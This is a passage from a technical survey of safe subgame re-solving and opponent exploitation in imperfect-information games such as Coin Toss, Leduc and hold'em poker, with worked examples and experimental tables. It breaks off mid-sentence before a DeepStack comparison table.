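Even with opt-outs, the solver treats each estimate as exact. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with two opponent hands whose estimated values are 1 and 10. One strategy holds them to 0.99 and 9.99. Another lets the first hand earn 1.01 but cuts the second to 0. The second strategy looks much better, since it would also be safe if the estimate of 1 were only 0.01 too low. But it exceeds that hand's opt-out value by 0.01, so the solver chooses the first strategy.

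Their remedy, distributional opt-out values, replaces each fixed value with a random draw around the estimate. The opponent sees the draw before deciding whether to enter, but the agent doesn't. Suppose both draws are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the two hands are equally likely.

| Strategy | Opponent's average, fixed values | Opponent's average, random values |
|---|---|---|
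| Hands earn 0.99 and 9.99 | 5.500 | 5.89 |
| Hands earn 1.01 and 0 | 5.505 | 5.70 |

With random opt-out values, the opponent's value for the second hand is often below 9.99, so the opponent enters for a profit. The second strategy removes that profit by cutting the hand's payoff to 0, so the solver now prefers it.

On each CFR iteration, the probability that the opponent enters the subgame with a given hand is the probability that a random draw of its opt-out value falls below what entering currently earns. The solver therefore doesn't have to represent every possible draw. If the estimated opt-out value is 10, a hand that earns 9.99 by entering enters about half the time, and one that earns 0 almost never enters.

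The spread of the draws controls how much the agent trusts its estimates. If the spread is very small, the game reduces to the one with fixed opt-outs. If it is very large, the opponent enters about equally often with every hand, and the agent minimizes the opponent's average value over the deal. This is the same as unsafe solving with the gadget game's deal as the range. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm set each hand's spread to the gap between its blueprint value and its true best-response value. This rule requires computing a full best response, which is impractical in full-size hold'em, so an agent there would have to guess the spread.

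### Crediting the opponent's earlier mistakes

An agent can also raise an opt-out value on purpose. In Coin Toss, an opponent who plays a Heads coin against the blueprint earns 0, but would earn 0.5 by selling it. Brown and Sandholm call this 0.5 difference a gift. The agent can let Play with Heads be worth up to 0.5 without giving the opponent a reason to choose it. With Tails, Play is already the better choice, so there is no gift.

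Reach solving adds such gifts to the opt-out values. With opt-out values of 0.5 for both faces, max-margin solving guesses each face half the time, and exploitability falls from 0.375 without the gift to 0.25. In poker, an opponent can give a gift at each earlier decision, for example by calling with a hand that should have folded, and these gifts add up.

DeepStack gets part of this benefit without calculating gifts. It leaves the opt-out values unchanged after an opponent action, so each hand's value still reflects its best action, even if the opponent chose a worse one.

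Several subgames may use the same gift, in which case they must share it. For example, in the version of Coin Toss described earlier, where chance shows both players a red or a black card after Play, the blueprint might guess each face half the time after either card. Play then earns 0 with Heads, so the gift is again 0.5. If the agent re-solves only after red, it can always guess Tails there. Play with Heads then earns 1 after red and 0 after black, or 0.5 on average, and the agent is unexploitable.

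But an agent that would do this after red would do the same after black, so it would always guess Tails. A Heads coin would then earn 1, and the exploitability would be 0.25, no better than the blueprint's. For safety, the increases in the subgames, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that subgame, must add up to at most the gift. Splitting the gift equally raises the Heads value by 0.5 after each card. Max-margin solving then guesses Heads 37.5% of the time and halves the exploitability to 0.125. With no gifts, it would return the blueprint's 50/50 strategy.

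Re-solving other subgames can also shrink or remove a gift. If Sell leads to a subgame that the agent would re-solve too, selling a Heads coin may end up worth only 0.25, so the gift is smaller than the blueprint suggests. Brown and Sandholm therefore count, in their theory and experiments, only what the opponent gave up by not choosing an action that ends the game at once, such as folding, because re-solving can't change those payoffs. Larger gifts based on the blueprint are still safe, but the smaller ones also guarantee a strict improvement when a best-responding opponent enters the subgame with a hand whose margin is positive.

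Zhang and Sandholm combined two methods in their 2021 work on knowledge-limited solving, where approximate values often make it impossible to keep every margin positive. Their agent first tries max-margin solving with gifts and keeps the result if all margins are positive, meaning it can improve against every hand. Otherwise, it uses a less cautious method and solves the game with opt-outs and gifts.

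### What the 2017 poker experiments found

The earlier comparison of unsafe solving, opt-outs and max-margin solving came from a larger experiment in which Brown and Sandholm tested all these methods in three poker games. Two were versions of flop hold'em with different numbers of bet sizes, and the third was turn hold'em, which ends after the fourth public card. The blueprints grouped about 55 million information sets per betting sequence into buckets on the turn, compared with 1.3 million on the flop.

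The next table adds the newer methods to the earlier figures for the larger flop game, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The "Estimated values" row and all rows below it use opt-outs.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Opt-outs, best-response values | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
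| Max-margin, best-response values | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Max-margin with unshared gifts | 130.3 | 66.8 | 16.4 |
| Estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimated, distributional | 49.6 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Estimated, distributional, gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |
| Estimated, distributional, unshared gifts | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Estimated opt-out values made the agent much less exploitable with the coarser blueprints. With the finest blueprint, they gave an exploitability of 30.1, worse than the 23.1 from the blueprint's own best-response values. Distributional estimates lowered it to 10.5, compared with 19.5 for max-margin solving with best-response values and 16.4 when unshared gifts were added. The distributional method was designed for this case, where the blueprint is already good and small errors in the estimates matter.

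The same methods gave these results in the other two games.

| Method | Small flop, 200 | 2,000 | 30,000 | Turn, 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 14.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Opt-outs, best-response values | 60.2 | 17.8 | 5.4 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin, best-response values | 30.1 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
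| Max-margin with gifts | 29.9 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
| Max-margin with unshared gifts | 24.9 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 333.4 | 229.4 | 175.5 |
| Estimated values | 11.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 120.6 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Estimated, distributional | 10.4 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 119.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| Estimated, distributional, gifts | 10.2 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 116.8 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| Estimated, distributional, unshared gifts | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

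Unsafe solving did best in the small flop game with 30,000 buckets, where it cut exploitability from 9.1 to 0.6. But it had the worst result in the larger game, which had the same number of buckets and more bet sizes.

In turn hold'em, safe solving with opt-outs and best-response values removed only a quarter to a third of the blueprint's exploitability, while estimated values removed about four fifths. These blueprints were poor, so limiting the opponent to the values they allowed was a weak constraint. An agent with a coarse blueprint should therefore use estimated values, preferably distributional ones, even though it loses the guarantee of being no more exploitable than the blueprint. The strategies that combined estimates, random draws and shared gifts were still less exploitable than the blueprint in all nine cases.

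Shared gifts added little because they are split across 1,755 strategically different flops, and many of those subgames cannot use their share. The "unshared" rows show results with each gift multiplied by 1,755, which breaks the safety rule but lowered exploitability every time. In a separate test on flop hold'em, exploitability was lowest when the factor was about 1,000. At 100,000, it was higher than with no gifts.

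Another experiment tested bets that the agent's abstraction doesn't include. In a version of flop hold'em with no card grouping, the opponent could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the agent's strategy covered only half-pot and full-pot bets. Each time the opponent bet three quarters of the pot, the agent either translated the bet to a nearby size or solved a new subgame that included it. Every solver that used opt-out values used estimates of them.

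| Response to the unexpected bet | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Action translation | 1,465 |
| Opt-outs | 150.2 |
| Max-margin with gifts, solving from before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving from before the bet | 148.3 |
| Max-margin | 122.0 |
| Max-margin with gifts | 119.1 |

Translation lost almost twice as much as folding every hand, which loses 750. Unsafe solving had to start from the position before the bet, because Bayes' rule gives no range after a bet that the blueprint's opponent never makes. This makes the subgame larger, since the agent must also work out a reply to every other bet. Opt-outs usually do better than max-margin solving when the values are estimates, but max-margin solving did better here, probably because the game had no card grouping and the estimates were therefore accurate.

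Libratus used these methods from the turn onward and re-solved after every later opponent bet. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands against four top professionals.

Newer experiments use smaller games. Kubíček and colleagues gave their gadget games exact best-response values, which removes the errors discussed here, and found that the choice among equally safe solutions also matters a great deal. In other experiments, Kubíček and colleagues used a network to estimate the opt-out values, and they attribute the slight rise in exploitability with opt-outs in their one-decision games to noise in those estimates. An agent whose blueprint is already close to equilibrium has little to gain from re-solving, so even a small error in the values can outweigh the gain.

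## Exploiting a suspected weakness while limiting the loss

The methods so far use an estimate of the opponent to play closer to an equilibrium. An agent can also use the estimate to win more than an equilibrium strategy would. In Coin Toss, always guessing Heads earns the agent 0.19 per game against an opponent who follows the blueprint, while the equilibrium strategy earns 0.

Every opponent strategy earns 0 against the equilibrium strategy, so the opponent loses nothing by following the blueprint until the agent starts guessing Heads. The opponent can then switch to a best response, and the agent loses 0.75 per game. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this the "being taught and exploited" problem in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*.

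### Restricted Nash responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) starts from a model of the opponent's whole strategy and solves a modified game that begins with a chance event hidden from the agent. With probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the model for the entire hand. Otherwise the opponent plays freely. The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game is called a restricted Nash response. At *p* = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

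DeepStack's aggressive mixture begins with the same hidden event as a restricted Nash response, with *b* in place of *p*, but it forces only the range on the opponent. A restricted Nash response also makes the forced opponent follow the model's later play, including its mistakes. Its free opponent needs no opt-out values, because the solve starts at the beginning of the game, where the real alternatives are still available.

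In Coin Toss, suppose the agent guesses Heads with probability *h*, at least 1/4, and Tails otherwise. It earns *h*/4 − 1/16 against an opponent who follows the blueprint and loses *h* − 1/4 to a best-responding one. Increasing *h* therefore risks four times what it gains. The restricted response is the equilibrium strategy for *p* below 0.8 and always guesses Heads for *p* above 0.8. The argument for the *b*/(1 − *b*) bound also shows that exploitability here is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) times what the agent gains over an equilibrium strategy if the model is right.

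Johanson and colleagues prove that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, no strategy with exploitability of ε or less earns more against the model. Suppose one did. It would do at least as well as the restricted response on the free hands, where the restricted response loses the full ε, and better on the forced hands. It would therefore do better in the modified game overall, so the restricted response could not have been part of an equilibrium.

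They tested this in limit hold'em with models of seven poker programs, each typically built from 5 million observed hands. For each model, they computed a best response and a restricted response, choosing *p* so that the restricted response was exploitable for about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand within their abstraction. The table shows results for four of the seven, in the same unit. "Worst other result" is the lowest score against any of the other programs, including a near-equilibrium one.

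| Target | Best response against target | Worst other result | Restricted response against target | Worst other result | Near-equilibrium strategy against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 | 41 |
| S2298 | 33 | −50 | 31 | −11 | 17 |

A60 is a very weak program, yet every best response built for a different program lost to it. The restricted responses kept a good part of the best responses' winnings and lost little against opponents they weren't built for. Johanson and colleagues then let a program choose among four restricted responses during matches of 1,000 hands. The program beat two competition programs it had no models of, by more than the near-equilibrium strategy did.

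If the opponent misleads the agent into building a false model of its play, a restricted Nash response can lose its full exploitability on every hand until the agent changes its strategy. In these tests, that was about 0.1 small bets per hand within the abstraction, and possibly more in the full game.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) limits the loss over a whole match instead of on each hand. The agent may risk only as much as it has already gained, in expectation, from the opponent's mistakes. The paper disproves Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game.

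*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how the budget works in games where the players see each other's hands after every round. The budget starts at 0. Each round, the agent computes a best response to its model and plays that response if its exploitability is within the budget. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round, the agent assumes the most harmful opponent consistent with what it saw, who makes the observed moves with the observed hand and plays perfectly with every other hand. It then adds to the budget its expected result against that opponent minus the value of the game.

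Suppose the opponent in Coin Toss can also resign and lose 1, and does so with a Heads coin while the agent plays the equilibrium strategy. An opponent who resigns with Heads and plays perfectly with Tails loses ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. The budget rises to 0.75, exactly enough for one round of always guessing Heads. If the opponent then plays a Tails coin, the budget drops back to 0.

In the original Coin Toss, the opponent can't make a mistake like this. Every choice is a best response to the agent's only equilibrium strategy, so the budget stays at 0 and the agent never exploits the opponent. This is the right result if the agent refuses to fall below the value of the game, because the opponent can plant a false model there without reducing its own expected winnings. Where planting a false model does reduce them, the agent has already gained at least as much as it later loses,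 so its expected total never falls below the value of the game.

The method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for large games, so Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the strategy the agent starts from. For the Coin Toss blueprint, that is −0.5. If the opponent now plays a Heads coin, the most harmful opponent consistent with this earns 0 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails, or 0.25 on average. This is 0.25 less than the 0.5 an opponent could earn in the worst case, so the budget rises by 0.25. Always guessing Heads is only 0.25 worse than the blueprint in the worst case, so the budget already allows it for one round. The guarantee is weaker, because an opponent who plants a false model can hold the agent to an average of −0.5 per game, although a best response to the blueprint could have done the same.

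### Safe Exploitation Search

Both methods solve the whole game again whenever the model changes. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, re-solve only the current subgame. Their method, Safe Exploitation Search, looks for the strategy that maximizes

α · Σ est(*I*) · margin(*I*) + (1 − α) · (smallest margin)

where est(*I*) is now the range that the model of this opponent predicts. They measure each margin from what the hand earns when both players follow the blueprint.

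At α = 0, this is max-margin solving. At α = 1, it is unsafe solving with the modeled range. Even then it isn't a full best response to the model, because the margins assume the opponent plays perfectly after entering the subgame. The gadget game is the aggressive mixture, except that the opponent chooses a hand on the free deals, as in max-margin solving.

When the model in Coin Toss is the blueprint's 60% Heads, the agent plays the max-margin strategy for every α below 5/6, guessing Heads 62.5% of the time. For α above 5/6, it always guesses Heads.

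Their theorem on safety compares the result with the least exploitable strategy the agent could reach by changing only the subgames it re-solves. Let Δ be the largest difference, for any hand, between the value used in the margins and the hand's value against that best reachable strategy. Let τ be the largest relative error of the estimated range, measured against the opponent's equilibrium range. The new strategy is then more exploitable than the best reachable one by at most

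2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

provided the denominator is positive. At α = 0 this is 2Δ, the same form as the max-margin bound of Brown and Sandholm.

The condition on the denominator is restrictive. If the model gives some hand ten times its equilibrium probability, τ is at least 9 and the theorem covers only α below 1/19. The theorem is therefore most useful when the opponent's range is close to equilibrium, where there is least to exploit. A planted model will usually be far from equilibrium. Even then, if some strategy can meet all the values, the bound from the aggressive mixture still holds, and the opponent's gain with any hand is at most α/(1 − α) times what the agent would gain over the max-margin strategy if the estimate were right.

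The theorem on gains gives a lower limit on the agent's result against the opponent's real range. That result is at least the best reachable strategy's result plus

((1 − α)/α) · (η − 2Δ) − εη

Here ε is the difference between the estimated and real ranges, summed over all hands. For each subgame, take the largest amount by which any hand earns more against the new strategy than against the best reachable one. The smallest of these amounts across subgames is η. The theorem guarantees a gain only if η is larger than 2Δ, meaning that the agent has given up a lot to some hand. In Coin Toss, Δ is 1 and η is never more than 1.5, so the theorem never guarantees a gain. Always guessing Heads still earns 0.3 more than the equilibrium strategy each time an opponent who follows the blueprint chooses Play.

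Liu and colleagues tested the method in Leduc hold'em and flop hold'em against near-equilibrium strategies, some with randomly altered action probabilities. In one comparison, they ran a version that forced the opponent to follow the model's later decisions, as a restricted Nash response does. The estimate had a small error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The table uses the paper's own scale.

| α | Exploitability, range only | Winnings, range only | Exploitability, whole strategy | Winnings, whole strategy |
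|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4 | 5.2 | 29.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.1 | 6.2 | 34.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 134.4 | −27.2 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 981.5 | −88.9 |

Using only the range was much more robust. But even with this small error, relying completely on the range earned less than ignoring it, and an α of 0.3 worked best. In flop hold'em with accurate estimates, exploitability kept falling as α rose, because these opponents' ranges were already close to equilibrium.

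They also compared Safe Exploitation Search with restricted Nash responses computed for the whole game. With 10 seconds of processor time per round, the whole-game solve didn't converge and did worse on both measures. With about 190 seconds, it won about as much as Safe Exploitation Search but was much more exploitable.

### OX-Search and adaptation safety

Earlier work on exploiting opponents measured safety against an equilibrium. Ge and colleagues object that holding an agent to the value of the game is too strict in a large game, because the agent is exploitable before it tries to exploit anyone. They call a method adaptation safe if it meets the ordinary condition for safe re-solving, which measures safety against the blueprint.

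Adaptation safety is also described informally as being no more exploitable than the agent would be if it weren't exploiting anyone. This is stricter than the formal condition if the agent would otherwise have re-solved. In Coin Toss, for example, max-margin solving reduces exploitability to 0.375, while an adaptation-safe method may leave it at the blueprint's 0.5.

Opponent-eXploitation Search (OX-Search) maximizes the average margin over the modeled range, Σ est(*I*) · margin(*I*), while keeping every margin nonnegative. Kubíček and colleagues' refinement, which uses the blueprint's range to break ties among safe strategies, solves the same problem when the modeled range is the blueprint's. In Coin Toss, both methods guess Heads 75% of the time.

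The safety guarantee holds whatever the model estimates, because no margin falls below zero. Ge and colleagues also prove a guarantee on gains. Let δ be the smallest margin under max-margin solving, and let ε be the largest value of (est − real)/est for any hand, where est and real are the hand's estimated and actual probabilities. Against an opponent who plays perfectly inside the subgame, the agent earns at least (1 − ε)δ more than the blueprint would. Every hand occurs at least 1 − ε times as often as the model predicts, and no hand has a negative margin, so the agent keeps at least a 1 − ε share of the gain predicted by the model.

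In Coin Toss, δ is 0.25. If the opponent arrives with 60% Heads, ε is 0 and the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.25, while the actual gain is 0.3. If the opponent has tricked the agent into adopting the model and arrives only with Tails, ε is 1 and the agent does exactly as well as the blueprint.

The gadget game is exactly the aggressive mixture, with

*b* = 1/(*n*β + 1)

where *n* is the number of opponent hands and β is a setting that has to be large enough. With 1,081 hands and β = 1, only one deal in 1,082 is forced, compared with nine in ten in DeepStack. Ge and colleagues prove that if β is too small, the opponent enters with some hand 100% of the time. An agent that sees this can raise β and solve again. In Coin Toss, any β above 0.2 is enough.

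The margin condition can rule out good strategies that are adaptation safe. The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint that plays rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the agent could switch to 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, which has the same exploitability and earns 0.25 instead of −0.25. But OX-Search would reject this strategy because it raises the opponent's value for rock from −0.25 to 0 and for paper from 0 to 0.25. The opponent's three values always add to zero, so lowering one raises another, and OX-Search would have to return the blueprint.

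The next table compares the methods in Coin Toss when the agent believes that the opponent follows the blueprint.

| Method | Guesses Heads | Earns if the model is right | Loses per game if the opponent planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Opponent Exploitation | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted Nash response, *p* below 0.8 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Safe Exploitation Search, α below 5/6 | 62.5% | 0.09 | 0.375 |
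| OX-Search | 75% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| Restricted Nash response, *p* above 0.8 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Safe Exploitation Search, α above 5/6 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The first two methods can keep the loss at zero because they solve the whole game. The blueprint's values constrain the two subgame methods, and here they rule out the equilibrium strategy.

Ge and colleagues criticize Safe Exploitation Search because its safety guarantee is approximate and needs strict assumptions, its α is hard to choose, and its errors can build up when the agent re-solves repeatedly during a hand. The Coin Toss results support the first two criticisms, since at α = 0.9 the agent is more exploitable than the blueprint even though its model of the range is exactly right. But the table shows that OX-Search can be more exploitable than Safe Exploitation Search at moderate settings. OX-Search guarantees only that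 the agent does no worse than its blueprint, so it offers little protection if the blueprint is weak.

Ge and colleagues set α to 0.3 for Safe Exploitation Search and used the same weight for a restricted Nash response that starts in the subgame. OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint in both Leduc and flop hold'em, and larger errors in the opponent model barely changed this. Safe Exploitation Search reduced exploitability in flop hold'em, where the blueprint used a coarse abstraction, but did less well in Leduc. Against opponents whose ranges the agent had misjudged, OX-Search earned about as much as Safe Exploitation Search in Leduc and more in flop hold'em. The restricted response earned the most in Leduc when the errors were small but fell behind as they grew. When the agent modeled a flawed opponent and then faced a near-equilibrium one, OX-Search did best in both games.

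All these opponents played close to equilibrium, so the experiments show more about safety than about how much OX-Search can win from a weak player.

### Mistakes the opponent has yet to make

Safe Exploitation Search and OX-Search use only the opponent's range, so they can't profit from mistakes later in the hand. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) identify a similar gap in earlier methods that do use the opponent's later strategy. When the agent searches only a few moves ahead, these methods assume perfect play beyond that point.

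One example is Battleships on a 2 × 2 board with one single-square ship each. The opponent fires at random but always leaves the top-left corner until last, so an agent that puts its ship there always wins. An earlier method that assumes perfect play beyond its search finds this placement only if it looks three opponent moves ahead. If it looks only one or two moves ahead, it earns 0.25, the value of the game.

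Adapting Beyond Depth-limit (ABD) computes a restricted Nash response during play. At the edge of the search, each player picks one of a few prepared strategies for the rest of the game, and the program estimates the result of each pairing by playing out sample games. In the forced branch, the opponent can only follow the opponent model, so the estimated values reflect mistakes the model makes later in the game.

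| Opponent in Leduc hold'em | Earlier method | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| Passive in round 1, aggressive in round 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Aggressive in round 1, passive in round 2 | 5 | 5 |
| The first, but folds to round 2 bets | 1 | 4.2 |
| The second, with the same change | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 random strategies, average | 2.48 | 2.54 |

Both methods had an accurate model here and assumed it was certainly right. ABD won most where the opponent's mistakes came late, but its gain against random strategies was small. ABD also found the corner that the opponent neglects in a 5 × 5 version of Battleships with more than 10^50 possible histories. It used three prepared strategies and 100 sample games per position.

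Milec and colleagues prove that ABD is equivalent to a restricted Nash response, and so gives the same protection against a planted model, if the prepared strategies include every pure strategy that isn't dominated by another. A mid-sized Battleships game would require about 10^25 of them. With only a handful of prepared strategies, the free opponent in the solver has fewer ways to punish the agent than a real one does, so the agent underestimates its risk. With two prepared strategies in Leduc, ABD couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy at any *p*. At *p* = 1, the solver considers no free opponent, so an opponent who pretends to neglect the corner in Battleships and then fires there first would sink the ship with one shot.

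### Letting trust grow with the evidence

All these methods take the model and the weight on it as given. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, that sets both from the hands played so far.

The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. In Leduc hold'em, it tracks 30 frequencies across 12 groups. For each frequency, it keeps a confidence interval that it can check after every hand without raising the risk of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5% if the opponent's strategy is fixed and the counts behave as the proof assumes.

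Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time in some group of situations, and the interval for this opponent's raising frequency is 35% to 65%. The agent treats a deviation as real only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Here the near edge is 25 points away, so the agent models the opponent as raising at that edge, 35% of the time. As the interval narrows, the near edge moves toward the true frequency, and the modeled opponent deviates further from equilibrium.

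At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent updates the model and computes a restricted response. Before playing any strategy, the agent calculates exactly how much a best response could win against it. If this exceeds a fixed budget, the agent lowers *p* and tries again. Otherwise, it tries up to two higher values of *p*.

The expected loss on any hand, relative to the value of the game, is therefore at most the budget plus a small error in the computed game value. This holds for any opponent, including one who knows the agent's strategy and has deliberately induced the agent's model. Li and Huang argue that earlier guarantees degrade when the model is wrong. That is true of Safe Exploitation Search but not of OX-Search, whose margins don't depend on the model.

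The method was tested with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand against 24 flawed Leduc opponents. Half made one or two large mistakes, and half made small deviations everywhere. Gains are measured in chips per hand over the last fifth of the match.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Most exploitable strategy played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
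| Probe, then switch fully once winnings confirm the mistake | 0.034 | 11 | no limit |
| Best response to the model on half the hands | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Confidence-scheduled | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

The fixed restricted response did almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from hedging against a cautious model. In another test on six of the opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 earned 0.235 but had an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget. The check is useful mainly because it prevents such overruns without anyone having to find a good *p* beforehand.

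Li and Huang also tested a planted model, with an opponent who first played a strongly flawed strategy and then switched to a best response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand overall, compared with 1.25 for a version with no budget. Against an opponent who always played a best response, the agent lost 0.063 on its worst hand, exactly what it had calculated for the strategy it was playing. None of 36,000 test hands in three games exceeded the loss limit by more than the solver's tolerance.

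The budget applies to each hand separately, so an opponent who used all of it every time could win up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Safe Opponent Exploitation would allow no expected loss over the match. An agent could combine the two by setting the budget to what the opponent has given away so far.

Gathering the evidence takes many hands. Of the 12 opponents with small deviations everywhere, the agent acted against 1 within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand, but in situations so rare that the agent earned nothing from them in 800 hands.

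In Leduc, computing a strategy takes 6.6 seconds and checking it takes 3 milliseconds. But the check goes through the entire game, so it isn't possible in a game as large as no-limit hold'em.

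## Checking whether a re-solved strategy is safe

An agent can check a re-solve with one pass over the subgame, without going through the entire game. The check matters because the safety proof assumes an exact solution, while real solvers stop early and often work from a skewed deal.

### One best-response pass

Li and Huang designed their check for games with three or more players, but it is simplest with one opponent. When the solver stops, the agent does the following:

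1. It keeps its new strategy fixed and works backward from the end of the subgame, giving the opponent the best action at every information set. This single pass takes about as much work as one CFR iteration and produces BV(*I*) for every opponent hand.
2. It subtracts BV(*I*) from w(*I*), the hand's value against the blueprint, to get the margin.
3. It multiplies the size of each negative margin by the probability that the deal and its own choices bring that hand to the subgame, and adds up the results.
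4. If the total exceeds a tolerance, it discards the new strategy and plays the blueprint.

In the notation of the gadget game, the total is

*k* · Σ *q(I)* · max(BV(*I*) − w(*I*), 0)

Exploitability can't rise by more than this, whatever method produced the strategy.

The weights *q(I)* must come from the game's actual deal, even if the solver used a mixed one. In the earlier Coin Toss example, a solver with a 95/5 deal stopped within 0.01 of the minimum and guessed Heads 85% of the time. The margins are 0.7 for Heads and −0.2 for Tails. With the solver's own weights, the total is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With the actual weights, it is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, which equals the rise in exploitability.

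The check can also reject a good strategy. In Coin Toss, for example, it rejects the equilibrium strategy, which has a total of 0.25 against the blueprint's values of 0 and 0.5. If the agent instead uses the opponent's values from before the choice between Sell and Play, which are 0.5 for either face of the coin, the equilibrium strategy passes and the 85% strategy still fails. An agent should therefore use the highest opt-out values that are still safe.

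Tolerances applied separately to each subgame add up when the agent would re-solve many of them. A limit of 0.02 big blinds on each of the 1,755 strategically different flops would allow about 35 big blinds per hand, which is no protection. Dividing each flop's total by *k* before comparing it with the tolerance solves this for the flops that can follow one betting sequence. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so together they raise exploitability by at most 0.02 big blinds.

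The pass must also reach the end of the game. If the search stops early and a neural network supplies the remaining values, a best-responding opponent may play in ways those values don't account for, and the computed margins can be too high. Li and Huang call this case the main open problem. For now, the check suits subgames that the agent can solve to the end, such as those on the river.

### Why the solver's own margins are too high

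The extra pass is needed because a gadget solver reports what each hand earns by entering and then playing the opponent's average strategy from the solve. That strategy is usually a little worse than a best response. Suppose that against the agent's final strategy a hand earns 2 chips by raising and 1 by calling, and the average strategy raises 70% of the time. The solver reports 1.7, but always raising earns 2. If the opt-out value is 1.8, the reported margin is 0.1 and the true margin is −0.2.

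The error can be largest for hands that the solver's opponent rarely brings into the subgame. CFR weights each iteration's strategy by how often the player's own choices lead to that point, so if a hand entered only in the first few iterations, its average strategy consists of early, poorly trained play. In the games Li and Huang tested, the reported margin was higher than the true margin for 33 of 40 groups of opponent states at the start of a subgame.

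### What match results don't show

The check compares one re-solve with the blueprint, so it doesn't measure how exploitable the whole program is. Researchers often play programs against each other instead of measuring exploitability, which can hide large weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a standard reinforcement-learning program to play Leduc hold'em. It lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium strategy, but a best response would have won about 2.4 per game against it, slightly more than a best response would win against a player who acts at random.

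Results against people have a similar limit. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. But no professional played more than 3,000 hands, so they had little time to find a weakness and practice exploiting it.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a test that needs little computation and works in games too large for computing an exact best response. Local best response plays ordinary hands against the agent. It uses the agent's strategy to calculate the agent's exact range after every action, then chooses its own action by assuming that nobody will bet again afterward.

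Suppose the pot is 10, and the opponent would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is then worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the agent fold 60% of its hands, and the opponent beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, the bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5

so local best response bets. It makes the same calculation for every bet size on its list and folds if every other action has a negative value.

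An opponent that follows the rules of poker can't win more on average against the agent than a true best response would, so its winnings, averaged over both seats, are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

Local best response can give a loose bound because it is greedy. Against a player who always calls, the best plan is to wait for all five public cards and then go all-in with the better half of hands. Those bets win three times out of four, so with 200 big blinds each the plan earns 200 × ½ × ½ = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response goes all-in as soon as it is ahead and earns only 34, but it earns 50 if it has to wait until the river. Lisý and Bowling saw the same effect with real programs. With 56 bet sizes available throughout the hand, local best response won 574 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean. When it could only check and call before the turn, it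 won 4,675.

Moravčík and colleagues ran the test on DeepStack in late 2016 and compared the result with earlier programs' results. The table gives the test's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the middle two columns, the test only checked and called before the turn.

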